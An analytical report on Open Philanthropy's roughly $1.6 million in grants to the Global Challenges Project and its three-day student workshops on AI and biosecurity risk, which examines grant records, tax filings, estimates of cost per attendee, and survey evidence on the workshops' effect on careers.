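# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Global Challenges Project and its student workshops

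## Open Philanthropy's student funding and the start of the Global Challenges Project

The Global Challenges Project (GCP) ran three-day workshops that introduced university students to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The workshops covered the risks from artificial intelligence and biotechnology, and careers in reducing existential risk. GCP began in 2021 as a small team that helped student group organizers, and became a US nonprofit in 2022. Open Philanthropy, its main funder on record, gave it about $1.6 million in three grants between March 2023 and November 2024.

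Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had by then directed more than $4 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, housing policy and farm animal welfare.

The GCP grants came from one team, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm, whether or not it threatens extinction. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. The team mostly funds efforts to increase the number and skill of people working on such risks, rather than the work itself. This is commonly called field-building, but Open Philanthropy calls it capacity building.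 The team concentrates on AI safety (work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm) and biosecurity (work to prevent or contain pandemics, including deliberately caused ones). Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* reports that the team has made more than 1,310 grants, totaling more than $500 million.

In 2022 the team was called Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism). Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists usually care a great deal about existential risk, since extinction would eliminate that future. At the time, Open Philanthropy described the team's job as helping such problems get the attention and resources they deserved, "at one level of indirection" from its grants for AI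 safety and biosecurity.

### Why the team paid for student groups

The team wanted to give away more money. In 2021 it called for proposals for outreach and community-building projects, and Eli Rose (2022) was still advertising the call a year later in *Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects*. In a March 2022 update on the team's work, Claire Zabel said it had been a mistake not to hire faster, and hoped that new kinds of projects would let the team sharply increase its grantmaking.

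In August 2022 Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel published a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, to explain two new fellowships for student organizers, the people who run university groups on EA, AI safety or a related subject. Zabel argued that saving money mattered much less than recruiting capable people, because money was abundant and might have to be spent soon to make any difference, while few people were motivated to do the work. She concluded that cost-effectiveness wasn't always the most useful measure, although the team did try to estimate it for its common or large uses of money.

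Many people already doing work that the team valued gave a university group part of the credit, so groups looked like a good source of recruits. Some groups had also done far better than others, even among top universities, and Zabel took this as a sign that the quality of the organizer matters. In one hypothetical example, raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour makes the group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of middling, and a middling group might have fewer than half as many strong members. Zabel was "pretty confident" that the raise would be worth its cost in that case. The team kept its own estimates private because they were rough and partly sensitive, so outsiders could follow this reasoning but not check it. The gap between groups might also come from differences between student bodies, which better pay would not change.

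Bergal and Zabel also wanted to fund groups that were not about EA. Zabel thought that most people working on longtermist projects had arrived through EA-style philosophy and then spent years building the same route for others. Someone newly convinced of the dangers of AI would hardly recruit that way, and would more likely just talk about AI to the people best placed to help. Preventing human extinction needs "no fancy philosophy", as Zabel put it, and a student who cares about AI but not about moral theory might get little from an EA group. People also associate EA with frugality and the global poor, which makes a well-paid EA organizer look odd, whereas they associate AI safety with the tech industry.

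All of this was more speculative than established. Bergal knew of relatively few such groups, including the new Harvard AI Safety Team, and gave their scarcity as a reason to experiment.

### The fellowships and similar grants

The University Organizer Fellowship, the larger of the two programs, mostly paid students for part-time work. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports EA groups, had run a similar program before 2022, and Open Philanthropy extended it to any university and to groups focused on AI safety, existential risk, forecasting or rationality. Most of the grants, by number, went to people working 15 hours a week or less. Under the terms Open Philanthropy later advertised, an American undergraduate typically received the equivalent of $21 to $27 an hour, and a full-time organizer in the US started at $5,500 to $7,000 a month. A group could commonly get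 another $2,000 to $40,000 a year for food, supplies and other expenses.

Bergal looked first for organizers who were truth-seeking and understood their group's subject, and treated ambition as a bonus. Bergal thought an ambitious organizer with a weak grasp of the ideas was a bigger risk than an unambitious one. By August 2022, the team had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly (60 percent). Open Philanthropy later reported that the fellowship's funding totaled about $5.87 million for 2022 to 2024, across more than 100 universities and cities, including Harvard and Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. It last updated that figure in April 2024, so the total leaves out most of that year.

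The Century Fellowship funded fewer people and gave each of them much more money. It gave people early in their careers two years of support, starting at $100,000 a year, to pursue whatever they thought would most help the long-term future. Fellows who supported student groups automatically got another $100,000 a year for group expenses. The first cohort had eight members, one of whom had outside funding. Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort* puts the cost of the other seven at $1,889,027, or about $270,000 each. At least three members had run EA groups, at Stanford, Columbia and Oxford. The program closed to applicants in September 2023 because shorter grants, or grants tied to a specific activity, had come to make more sense in almost every case, according to Open Philanthropy's *The Century Fellowship*.

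The team also paid for programs that taught students directly:

- In March 2022 it recommended $509,543 for a summer of student research on existential risk in Cambridge, England, according to Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative — Summer Research Program*, an entry in a database that reproduces the funder's grant descriptions. The next round, in January 2023, cost $822,620, by the figure in Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge Fellowship (2023)*.
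- In June 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $207,000 over 18 months for a research fellowship at the University of Chicago, open to undergraduates and graduate students. It followed this with $285,000 in May 2023, as Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2023)* records.
- In July 2022 it recommended about $321,838 for a summer camp on EA ideas for high-school and first-year college debaters, the subject of Longterm Wiki's *Apollo Fellowship — Effective Altruism Debate Camp*.

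In March 2023, Open Philanthropy made its first grant to GCP, for $687,589. The amount was between those of the two Cambridge awards, so it was not unusual for the team's spending on students.

### GCP as a service for organizers

Bergal wrote that Open Philanthropy's team would not offer the organizers it funded mentorship, retreats or other hands-on support, at least for now, and would refer them to others who did. Bergal named GCP as one source of such help, along with CEA's accelerator program for new groups, EA Cambridge, and various one-off programs and retreats. Zabel was glad that both CEA and GCP existed, partly because several strong organizations in one field put some healthy pressure on each other.

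By then, GCP had been doing this work for more than a year with money from other funders. The first was the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to EA projects. In the spring of 2021 it made two grants totaling $139,200 to a team of four: Emma Abele, James Aung, Bella Forristal and Henry Sleight. Abele had led the EA group at Brown University and Aung the one at Oxford, and both groups were reputed to be among the most successful anywhere. The larger grant, $84,000, mainly paid a year's salaries, with Abele and Aung working full-time and the other two half-time.

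Buck Shlegeris, the fund manager who wrote up the decision in the EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, wanted many competing projects to serve student groups, for example by sending out good speakers, writing workshop materials, or holding events for organizers. CEA was already hiring for this kind of work, but Shlegeris thought it was too important to leave to a single attempt. Shlegeris described Abele and Aung as energetic and entrepreneurial, and thought they "might do a good job" of choosing projects. To decide on a renewal, Shlegeris planned to find out whether organizers had found the team particularly helpful and to judge the quality of what it produced, though neither test would have shown whether any students changed careers.

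Max Daniel, another manager of the fund, had a more general doubt about the round, in which the fund made 26 grants. He was unsure how high the bar for a grant should be, and could imagine a reasonable strategy under which it made fewer than five.

The second grant, of $55,200, paid for about ten people who worked on student groups to live together in Oxford over the summer. It covered travel and stipends, at roughly $5,500 per person. The stay was meant to help them get to know each other and trade advice. A few came from groups that were not yet well established, and Shlegeris expected those groups to benefit from the time with experienced organizers.

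The fund liked the results enough to give another $174,000 before the end of the year to the Global Challenges Project (GCP), formerly the Student Career Team. In *September-December 2021*, Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues named Abele, Aung and Sleight as GCP's leaders. They praised the Oxford summer program, the advice and other services for university groups, and EA Books Direct, a scheme GCP had taken over that let groups order free books to give away. The grant covered the core team, as well as salaries and expenses at student groups that GCP managed itself. Shlegeris thought the summer program "very valuable", though the fund published no feedback from organizers alongside that assessment. The fund gave a further $50,000 in July 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Support for the Global Challenges Project*, which brings the fund's support to at least $363,200.

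When CEA published its guidance for new university organizers in July 2022, it credited a GCP presentation for much of the specific wording, which is some independent evidence that the advice spread.

### From organizers to workshops

Abele described GCP early on as a "new meta EA org", meaning one that serves the movement rather than a particular cause. Its plans for 2022 fit that description. In February, CEA's newsletter *Funding for EAG/EAGx, more 80k advising, and a student leader summit* carried a call for up to ten summer interns, who would start in Oxford or Berkeley and all finish in Berkeley. It also announced a three-night summit for organizers in the English countryside in April, after a large EA conference in London. GCP paid for everything at the summit, and its *About the Group Organiser Summit* promised to cover travel, lodging and tickets for the conference too.

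Aung suggested why organizers might need so much help in an EA Forum reply to a critic who thought student groups were putting good people off. Aung wrote that most organizers were overstretched, with only a few hours a week to spare, so they talked mainly to students who already agreed with them. Aung thought this might be a reason to invest more in the groups, and also wanted more groups devoted to a single cause, such as AI alignment. This was close to what Bergal and Zabel hoped for.

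At some point GCP began to teach students itself. In an undated notice, it invites students interested in EA to Berkeley for three days over the Thanksgiving break to examine the arguments about existential risk from AI and biotechnology and to meet professionals in those fields. The event is free, and GCP offers help with travel. The August 2022 post listed a very similar idea, events where promising new group members could meet professionals, among useful projects that nobody was clearly responsible for. It is unclear whether GCP took the idea from that post.

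The change was gradual. The purposes of Open Philanthropy's first grant to GCP, in March 2023, still included a summer program for group leaders. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Global Challenges Project General Support 2024* lists student workshops as the only purpose.

### The December 2024 change

Open Philanthropy was also moving away from EA groups. In December 2024, Rose (2024) announced in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that the University Organizer Fellowship would stop accepting applications from EA-focused groups at the end of the month, for either organizers' time or expenses. CEA would handle those requests again, as it had before 2022. Groups focused on AI safety and other subjects could still apply.

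The reasons were mostly administrative. Rose wrote that funding university groups well takes a lot of energy, and the team was giving in more areas than in 2022. CEA already mentored organizers and ran retreats for them, so it knew the groups better than a distant funder did. Good Ventures also wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies, though Rose called the link to this decision indirect and said that the foundation was not abandoning EA student groups. The team had not changed its mind about the value of such groups.

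A second change, which also applied to AI safety groups, ended new stipends for undergraduate organizers, though graduate students and full-time non-students could still get them. Rose called this a tough decision. In the team's surveys, organizers reported that stipends had raised their motivation and hours substantively but not enormously. They also reported that other students often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends. The reasoning was that students who already had unconventional ideas to explain should not also have to defend their pay. In 2022, Zabel had preferred to explain unusual spending rather than give it up for fear of disapproval, and had expected AI safety groups to have less trouble over pay.

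The stipend decision drew most of the criticism. Oliver Habryka argued that a funder which gives up cost-effective grants to look frugal ends up wasting more. Another commenter said that Habryka's organization, Lightcone, was in conflict with Good Ventures. One reader answered Habryka that paying organizers isn't necessarily cost-effective just because they work more hours, particularly if the pay makes a group less appealing to altruistic students. Another asked for an exception for students who need the money, since unpaid organizing favors those whose families can support them.

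Neither change applied to GCP's workshops. The month before, the project had received another $496,000 to run them, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Challenges Project General Support November 2024*.

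## What the grant records show: amounts, dates and purposes

Open Philanthropy's three grants to GCP came to $1,624,589.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | $687,589 | EA community-building projects, including a summer program for EA group leaders and a mentorship program |
| March 2024 | $441,000 | Student workshops on reducing risks from AI and biotechnology |
| November 2024 | $496,000 | Student workshops on AI safety and biosecurity |

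The second grant was about a third smaller than the first, but GCP's monthly funding may have barely changed. The third grant came only eight months after the second, and the two 2024 grants totaled $937,000. Open Philanthropy didn't publish how long each grant had to last. If each covered the months until the next, GCP got about $57,000 a month from the first and $55,000 a month from the second.

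### From community building to workshops

In its March 2023 description, Open Philanthropy named a mentorship program to pair newer members of the effective altruism community with more experienced ones, but did not mention workshops. It did not mention effective altruism in its March 2024 description or in the one for its November 2024 grant.

GCP was running workshops before Open Philanthropy's first recorded grant. Its tax return for 2022, reproduced on Siviq, a website of nonprofit financial data, reports nine workshops that year and plans for another 12 in 2023. The first grant may also have paid for some workshops, since the word "including" does not rule that out.

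Open Philanthropy did stop listing the summer program and the mentorship program among the things it was paying for. GCP may have ended them or found other money for them, or the funder may have lost interest. GCP's 2022 return describes a summer program in Berkeley for seven student organizers, while its 2023 return, reproduced in Siviq's *Global Challenges Project Inc*, doesn't mention one. This is weak evidence that the summer program ended, because GCP copied most of the 2023 description word for word from the year before, including the sentence about nine workshops in 2022, although it did delete the paragraph on the summer program.

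The copied text also calls the workshops a hub for EA students. GCP signed that return in February 2024, a month before Open Philanthropy described the same workshops without mentioning EA. The new wording may reflect how the funder wanted to present its spending rather than a change in who attended.

Later editing probably doesn't explain the shift in purpose, although Open Philanthropy seems to have revised some of its grant descriptions. Good Ventures' copy of the March 2023 description places the grant under work to improve "the long-run future", while Open Philanthropy's copy refers to global catastrophic risk, in line with the team's newer name. The sentence about what the money was for is the same in both. The two copies of the March 2024 description also match on the purpose.

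Open Philanthropy gave workshops as the purpose of both 2024 grants but titled them "General Support", which usually means that the recipient can spend the money as it chooses. It is unclear whether GCP had to spend the money on workshops or had no other large project by then.

### GCP's income in 2023

GCP reported $887,589 in contributions for 2023 on its Form 990, the public return that US nonprofits file each year with the tax authority. That is exactly $200,000 more than the March grant of $687,589. Such a round difference would be unlikely if the grant had been paid in parts over several years, so GCP probably received all of it in 2023. If so, the grant made up about 77 percent of the year's contributions. This is consistent with GCP's practice of counting income when the cash arrives, but the public copy of the return leaves out donors' names, so it isn't enough to confirm the timing.

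The only other income that year was $33,718 in refunds. GCP reported no revenue from fees, so it depended on donors. It ended 2023 with $110,914, enough for about six weeks at that year's rate of spending. The next Open Philanthropy grant came in March.

The first grant appears to have paid for events of some kind. GCP spent about $539,000 on venues and participants' travel in 2023. Its other contributions, its refunds and the cash it had at the start of the year came to about $316,000. If the whole grant arrived that year, at least $223,000 of it must have gone to venues and travel. GCP did not divide these costs by project, so some of that money could have gone to a summer program.

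### Who paid for 2022?

GCP reported $650,375 in contributions for 2022, its first year as a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy has published no grant to GCP from that year. It commonly mentions the previous grant when it renews one, as it did in both 2024 descriptions. It mentioned no earlier support in the March 2023 description, which suggests that this was its first direct grant to GCP. If so, Open Philanthropy supplied about 45 percent of GCP's contributions over 2022 and 2023, and other sources supplied the rest, including most or all of the money for the first nine workshops.

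The public copy of the 2022 return also withholds donors' names, but its figures show that GCP had at most three large donors, who gave at least 95 percent of the money. To qualify as publicly supported, a charity like GCP has to add up the part of each donor's gifts that exceeds 2 percent of the charity's total support, leaving out gifts from other publicly supported charities. In 2022 that threshold was about $13,000, and the amounts above it came to $604,784. Each large donor also gave the $13,000 below the threshold, so four of them would have given more than GCP received in total.

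GCP repeated the calculation in its 2023 return for both years together. The threshold was now about $31,400, and the amounts above it totaled $769,366. That total can't include the March 2023 grant, which would have pushed it above $1.2 million. GCP apparently treated the grant as money from a publicly supported charity, perhaps one that holds and pays out funds on behalf of donors.

Both years' totals come out to the dollar, after rounding, on the following assumptions:

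- One donor gave $600,800 in 2022 and another $200,000 in 2023.
- A second donor gave $30,000 in 2022.
- Nobody else gave enough to cross the line, apart from the exempt March 2023 grant.

Other combinations are possible, but it is striking that such round numbers fit both returns. If they are right, one donor gave 92 percent of GCP's contributions in 2022 and, in 2023, the $200,000 that did not come from the March grant. The different tax treatment suggests that this donor was not the legal entity that paid the March grant. This is some evidence against Open Philanthropy as the source of the 2022 money, but it is not decisive, since a funder can pay through more than one entity.

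### The EA Infrastructure Fund and indirect support

The EA Infrastructure Fund is the only donor on record for 2022. Its July grant of $50,000 would be about 8 percent of that year's contributions. Some of its earlier $174,000 grant may also belong to 2022, because the report by Daniel and colleagues lists two payout dates for it, January 31, 2022 and September to December 2021. If both grants were counted in full, they would account for $224,000, about a third of the year's contributions, and leave $426,375 with no known source.

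Even that may be too generous. Only $45,591 of the year's contributions fell outside the large-gift total. If GCP had treated the fund as a publicly supported charity, the whole $50,000 would have been left out. So either GCP counted the fund, or the organization behind it, as an ordinary large donor, or the 2022 figure doesn't include the full $50,000. The money might have arrived in another year or gone directly to people on the team.

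Some of the fund's money came from Open Philanthropy in the first place:

- Open Philanthropy gave the fund $500,000 in October 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*.
- In February 2022 it recommended $7,783,000 over two years for the fund and a sister fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, as recorded in Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support*.
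- In September 2022 Open Philanthropy added $4,929,000 for the EA Infrastructure Fund alone, too late to have paid for the July grant to GCP.

Nobody has published how much of this money reached GCP. The fund gave out $2,445,941 in the round that included GCP's $174,000 grant. If it spent all of Open Philanthropy's $500,000 in that round and its donors' money mixed evenly, roughly a fifth of GCP's grant, or $36,000, came from Open Philanthropy. The share could have been higher by July 2022, after the much larger February award, but the July grant was only $50,000. Even if every dollar the fund gave GCP had come from Open Philanthropy, those grants could account for at most a third of GCP's 2022 contributions.

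In EA Funds' *May-August 2021* report, the fund's managers wrote that Open Philanthropy's money would be crucial if the fund was to support every sufficiently good project. They also warned that a project funded by both might receive more in total than anyone had deliberately chosen.

### What Open Philanthropy left out

Open Philanthropy published two sentences about each grant to GCP, one on its purpose and one on the program it came from. It gave no reasons for the grants, no target for the number of workshops or students, and no payment schedule. It also published no evaluation of the earlier grants when it renewed its support.

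The description of the $7,783,000 award is about as short as GCP's, although it gives a two-year term. For the earlier October 2021 award, Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* names Claire Zabel as the grant investigator and notes that she and CEA staff reviewed the text before publication. The GCP descriptions name no investigator, so outsiders can't tell whose judgment Open Philanthropy relied on.

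The EA Infrastructure Fund was more open about its reasons at first. Buck Shlegeris explained the $174,000 grant by citing the summer program and GCP's good thinking about strategy for student groups. These reasons are brief and rest on one person's impression, but a reader can at least disagree with them. The fund accepted about 78.5 percent of applications in that round, which its managers attributed mostly to an unusually large share of applications from EA university groups. A grant was therefore not a strong sign of quality in itself, though the managers did single out GCP as a highlight.

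The fund's explanations then became shorter too. Fund managers had previously written public reports that set out their reasoning. In October 2022, *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database* (calebp, 2022) announced a database that lists each grant's fund, recipient and amount with a short project summary. The $50,000 grant to GCP dates from July 2022, after the last round covered by the earlier reports, and has no published explanation.

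Open Philanthropy's two renewals are some evidence that it was satisfied with GCP, since it could have stopped funding it after the first year. But it may have been judging the students' later careers, their feedback, or how well GCP ran its events, and these criteria would support very different conclusions about whether the workshops worked.

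## What tax filings and announcements show: workshop format, reach and cost

GCP looked for students who already had some interest in AI safety or biosecurity. In the EA Forum post *Apply to attend a Global Challenges Project workshop in 2025!*, LNE (2024) invited students aged 18 or over to six workshops. Suitable applicants included people who thought the two fields deserved serious thought but were unsure how much to prioritize them, people who had done some introductory reading and wanted to discuss it, and people already planning a career in one of the fields. Some in the last group would presumably have entered the field without a workshop.

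GCP posted the same invitation on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk. The invitation offered students the chance to meet others "who think seriously about effective altruism, AI safety, and biosecurity". This suggests that the workshops changed less than the wording of Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions, which stopped mentioning effective altruism.

### Getting a place

The application took 15 to 30 minutes, and most deadlines fell about six weeks before the event. Global Challenges Project's *Advice for Applying to Our Workshops* mainly recommended reading introductory material on AI and biological risk before applying. GCP then assigned more reading to everyone it admitted, so that people from different backgrounds would arrive knowing the basics.

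GCP tried to pick the applicants who would benefit most at their current stage, and told people that a rejection was no reason to give up on the field. It didn't publish how many students applied or what share it accepted, so it is hard to know how selective the workshops were. According to *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, some applicants for a June 2026 workshop in Oxford could expect a short interview, but another nonprofit, Kairos, had taken over the program by then, so GCP may not have interviewed anyone.

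The early Thanksgiving workshop was free, but by 2025 GCP charged $35 per person, which covered meals and a bed on site. GCP reported no fee income for 2022 or 2023, so it probably introduced the charge after 2023. Six workshops of 35 people would have brought in only $7,350, and GCP may have wanted the fee mainly to discourage people from dropping out.

Travel was a bigger expense for many students. GCP offered help to those who could not otherwise come, but in 2025 it limited this by region:

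| Workshop location | Where students could get travel support |
|---|---|
| Boston | North and South America |
| Oxford | Europe, Africa and Oceania |
| Berkeley | North America, South America and Oceania |

Asia is missing from all three lists. *October Workshop*, an AI-written listing for the 2025 Boston event, describes it as open to undergraduates and graduate students worldwide, but students from Asia would apparently have had to pay for their own flights.

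Students who got travel support could still have to find most of the money themselves. In *Travel funding to attend biosecurity and AI safety workshop at Oxford*, a request on the crowdfunding site Manifund, an early-career microbiologist from Calgary asked donors to add to GCP's contribution to a December 2024 trip. GCP had offered $535, its maximum, toward a total cost of $1,573 to $2,073. The request received no bids. The applicant had first tried for a September workshop in Berkeley, but visa problems ruled out the US until at least 2026. Under the 2025 rules, someone coming from Canada would not have qualified for any support to reach Oxford, so GCP either introduced the regional limits later or made exceptions.

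### The three days

The 2025 workshops with fixed dates all ran from Friday to Monday. Students lived on site, which left the evenings free for conversation. GCP promised an overview of each field, career advice, and sessions with professionals.

GCP's 2022 tax return, as reproduced by Siviq, gives the fullest description of the teaching. The program combined lectures and panel discussions with breakout sessions, where smaller groups discussed emerging threats and ways to reduce them. Speakers came from fields including computer science, biology and global health. This is GCP's own account and does not include a timetable, so it is unclear how the days were divided between AI and biotechnology, or between teaching and career advice.

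Smith, a student who attended one workshop, recalled in *Apply for Global Challenges Project's fall workshop in Boston by Sep 8* that four experts presented their research and then "hung around for hours to chat". The other participants came from around the world, and Smith spent much of the weekend talking with them in groups or one to one. Smith went with three others from Williams College in Massachusetts and reported no earlier contact with EA outside the college.

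Smith enjoyed the event and was encouraging members of the Williams EA group to apply, while less satisfied attendees had little reason to post anything. The recommendation still supports GCP's own description of the format, and it suggests that much of the value lay in informal access to experts. It also shows that GCP found some students through past attendees like Smith, who hoped that Williams would again send enough people to fill a carpool.

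### The 2022 summer program

GCP chose the seven participants in its Berkeley summer program from what it called a pool of top student group organizers. The program was probably the internship GCP had advertised that February.

They worked on projects to build the EA and existential risk communities, with mentoring from GCP. The projects included organizing local events, writing educational materials and forming partnerships with other organizations. GCP did not name the projects or report how long the program lasted. It also didn't report the program's cost separately, which makes it harder to estimate what the workshops cost that year.

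### How many workshops, and how many students?

The tax returns and announcements give a number of workshops for each year, but only the first is a count of events that took place:

- GCP held nine workshops in 2022.
- It planned 12 for 2023.
- It planned six for 2024.
- It planned six for 2025: three in Oxford, two in Boston and one in Berkeley.

The 2023 return uses copied text and gives no count for 2023. The figure of 12 may still be fairly reliable, because GCP signed the return containing that figure in late September 2023, when most of the year's events should have been over or already scheduled. But GCP may have written the text months earlier and never updated it.

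Sources point to four workshops in 2024. The Calgary applicant mentioned one in Berkeley in September and one in Oxford in December. Smith advertised one in Boston for the weekend of October 18 and had attended another in January. Smith's post is undated but probably from 2024, when October 18 was a Friday and the September 8 deadline fell on a Sunday, matching GCP's usual schedule.

GCP probably did not follow its 2025 plan exactly. An Oxford listing that year had an application deadline of August 1, which fits none of the announced workshops. When Kairos announced it was taking over, it said the workshops would pause and the next one would probably be in March or April 2026. The workshops planned for Berkeley in November and Oxford in December may therefore not have happened.

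GCP published no attendance totals. The best substitute is the same Oxford listing, *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop*, which gives typical attendance as 20 to 35 people. If that was also true in 2022, the nine workshops that year reached 180 to 315 people. At the same attendance, all 33 workshops would have reached 660 to 1,155 people, if they all ran.

The range is plausible for this kind of event. Kairos (2026) expected to run six in-person workshops between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each. But these may not all have been GCP workshops, and they came after a surge of interest in AI safety, so they are weak evidence about attendance in 2022.

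### Where the money went

GCP spent $609,109 in 2022 and $892,739 in 2023, an increase of 47 percent.

| Expense | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' lodging (2022) or venue rental (2023) | $241,936 | $295,044 |
| Participants' travel | $113,850 | $244,121 |
| Contractors | $160,569 | $187,845 |
| Wages | $5,290 | $53,463 |
| Guest honorariums (speakers' fees) | $9,607 | $33,696 |
| Everything else | $77,857 | $78,570 |
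| Total | $609,109 | $892,739 |

The project spent about 58 percent of its total spending in 2022 and 60 percent in 2023 on housing students and getting them to the workshops. The 2023 return lists venue rental but not lodging, though the rent probably included bedrooms, since the workshops were residential. Neither return has a line for food, which may be part of the venue costs or the payments to contractors.

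GCP's travel spending more than doubled in 2023, while the lodging or venue line rose by 22 percent. GCP may have brought students from farther away or paid the travel costs of a larger share of attendees. Even if it ran all 12 workshops with 35 people at each, it spent an average of $581 per attendee on travel, including those who needed no help. That is more than the $535 maximum it offered the Calgary applicant a year later. GCP may have become less generous after 2023, or set different limits for different applicants.

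Speaker fees were low by comparison, at about $1,100 per workshop in 2022 and $2,800 in 2023 if GCP held the 12 workshops it planned. Many of the professionals may have come for little or no pay, in which case the accounts would understate the value of their time.

The same is true of some of GCP's own staff. Emma Abele, its president, worked an average of 50 hours a week in 2022 and 10 in 2023, and GCP reported paying Abele nothing in either year. The EA Infrastructure Fund may have paid some of the team directly. According to Siviq's copy of the 2023 return, GCP paid five employees a total of $53,463 in wages, or less than $11,000 each on average. They must have worked part-time or for only part of the year. GCP spent far more on contractors, though none received over $100,000.

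GCP classed at least 98 percent of its spending in both years as program expenses rather than management or fundraising. This isn't good evidence of efficiency, because the 2022 program total included $31,000 in legal fees, which may well have been for setting up the organization.

### What did each attendee cost?

If the $441,000 grant from March 2024 paid for the six workshops that GCP planned that year, each workshop cost $73,500. With 20 to 35 people at each, that is $2,100 to $3,675 per attendee. With 30 people, as at the later Kairos events, it is $2,450.

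The other years give similar results:

| Source of the money figure | Workshops | Cost per workshop | Cost per attendee |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spending in 2022: $609,109 | 9 held | $67,700 | $1,930–$3,380 |
| All spending in 2023: $892,739 | 12 planned | $74,400 | $2,130–$3,720 |
| March 2024 grant: $441,000 | 6 planned for 2024 | $73,500 | $2,100–$3,675 |
| November 2024 grant: $496,000 | 6 planned for 2025 | $82,700 | $2,360–$4,130 |

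The rows' agreement on cost per attendee is weaker evidence than it seems, because every row uses the same attendance range. If GCP's earlier workshops drew 50 people or only 15, the cost per attendee for those years would be well outside the estimated cost range. The cost-per-workshop figures are somewhat stronger, since they come from different sums of money and different numbers of events. They suggest that GCP needed roughly $70,000 to $80,000 per workshop.

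The 2022 figure is the only one based on both actual spending and a count of workshops held. It is inflated by the summer program and the legal fees, but it leaves out Abele's work. Even a modest salary of $60,000 for Abele would have added about $6,700 per workshop.

The cost estimates for 2023 depend heavily on whether the planned workshops took place. If GCP ran only nine again, each cost about $99,000, or $2,830 to $4,960 per attendee.

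The 2024 estimate rests on several assumptions of its own:

- **The grant was the only money.** If it made up only 77 percent of GCP's contributions, as the previous grant apparently did in 2023, and GCP spent everything on the six workshops, each cost about $95,000, or $2,700 to $4,700 per attendee.
- **The grant paid for all six.** The workshop that Smith attended in January probably took place before the grant. If that was one of the six and the money covered only the other five, the cost rises to $88,200 per workshop, or $2,520 to $4,410 per attendee.
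- **All the money went on workshops held in 2024.** Open Philanthropy published no time limit for the grant. If some of the money was left for 2025, the 2024 workshops were cheaper than the estimate.

The 2025 estimate is the least reliable. If the last two workshops did not happen, dividing the Open Philanthropy grant by six is wrong, but dividing it by four is also wrong because GCP may not have spent the money set aside for those two.

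After seeing GCP's data, Kairos said the workshops cost about as much per participant as SPAR, its remote research mentorship program. It gave no dollar figure in that announcement, so the comparison can't be used to check these estimates. The similar cost is surprising for a residential event, though a workshop lasts only three days.

The estimates allow a rough comparison with Open Philanthropy's other spending on students. It typically paid American undergraduates $21 to $27 an hour to organize groups, so the estimated cost of one workshop attendee in 2024 would have covered between 78 and 175 hours of an organizer's time. Which was the better use of money depends on how many people each approach brought into the field who would not have come otherwise.

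## Evidence on whether the workshops changed careers

The best public evidence comes from two surveys, in 2020 and 2023, in which Open Philanthropy asked people what had led them to their current work. The respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to start.

In their August 2022 post, Bergal and Zabel reported how respondents divided credit for their career paths among the EA-related sources that had influenced them, such as organizations and pieces of writing. Respondents gave 6 to 7 percent of the credit to EA groups, and between two thirds and three quarters of that went to student groups, or about 4 to 5 percent of the total. The total leaves out influences unconnected to EA, such as a parent or a favorite professor, so student groups' share of all influences was probably even smaller. Zabel nevertheless saw the result as a reason to make running groups an attractive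 career.

The figure probably comes from the 2020 survey, before GCP existed, and it concerns groups that students could attend for years rather than three-day events, so it is not evidence about GCP.

### Seven mentions in 2023

Asya Bergal published more detail about the second survey in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). The team had asked 329 people to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty percent named at least one program or organization the team was funding.

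| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit | 66 | 20% |
| EA conferences | 38 | 12% |
| GCP | 7 | 2% |
| SERI MATS, a research training program | 6 | 2% |

Seven people is not many, but GCP had little time to influence anyone before the survey. Bergal noted that the survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, and GCP ran nine workshops in 2022. Many of that year's students would still have been at university during the survey. SERI MATS, now called MATS, did no better in the survey and later became one of the team's biggest grantees, so a low count in 2023 does not mean a program was failing.

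Some of the seven may also have been crediting GCP for its summer program or its early help for organizers rather than for a workshop. That help may have contributed to some of the 82 mentions of university groups.

Bergal acknowledged that the team found survey respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do field-building themselves, and that respondents may have been more likely to think of Open Philanthropy's grantees because Open Philanthropy was asking. The team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data.

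A bigger problem for judging GCP is that the survey started with people who had entered the field or were close to it, so it can't show how many attendees went into other fields. If GCP's 2022 workshops reached 180 to 315 people, seven would be 2 to 4 percent of them. This isn't a success rate, because the survey missed many people in the field and some of the seven may never have attended a workshop.

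There was also no comparison group. A student who was already planning a career in AI safety could sincerely name GCP as a top influence even if they would have ended up in the same job without it. Comparing attendees with applicants GCP narrowly rejected would be more informative, though still imperfect. This should be feasible by now, because a reply under Bergal's post reported that even some university students go from first getting involved to doing useful work in less than a year.

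### What people said about similar workshops

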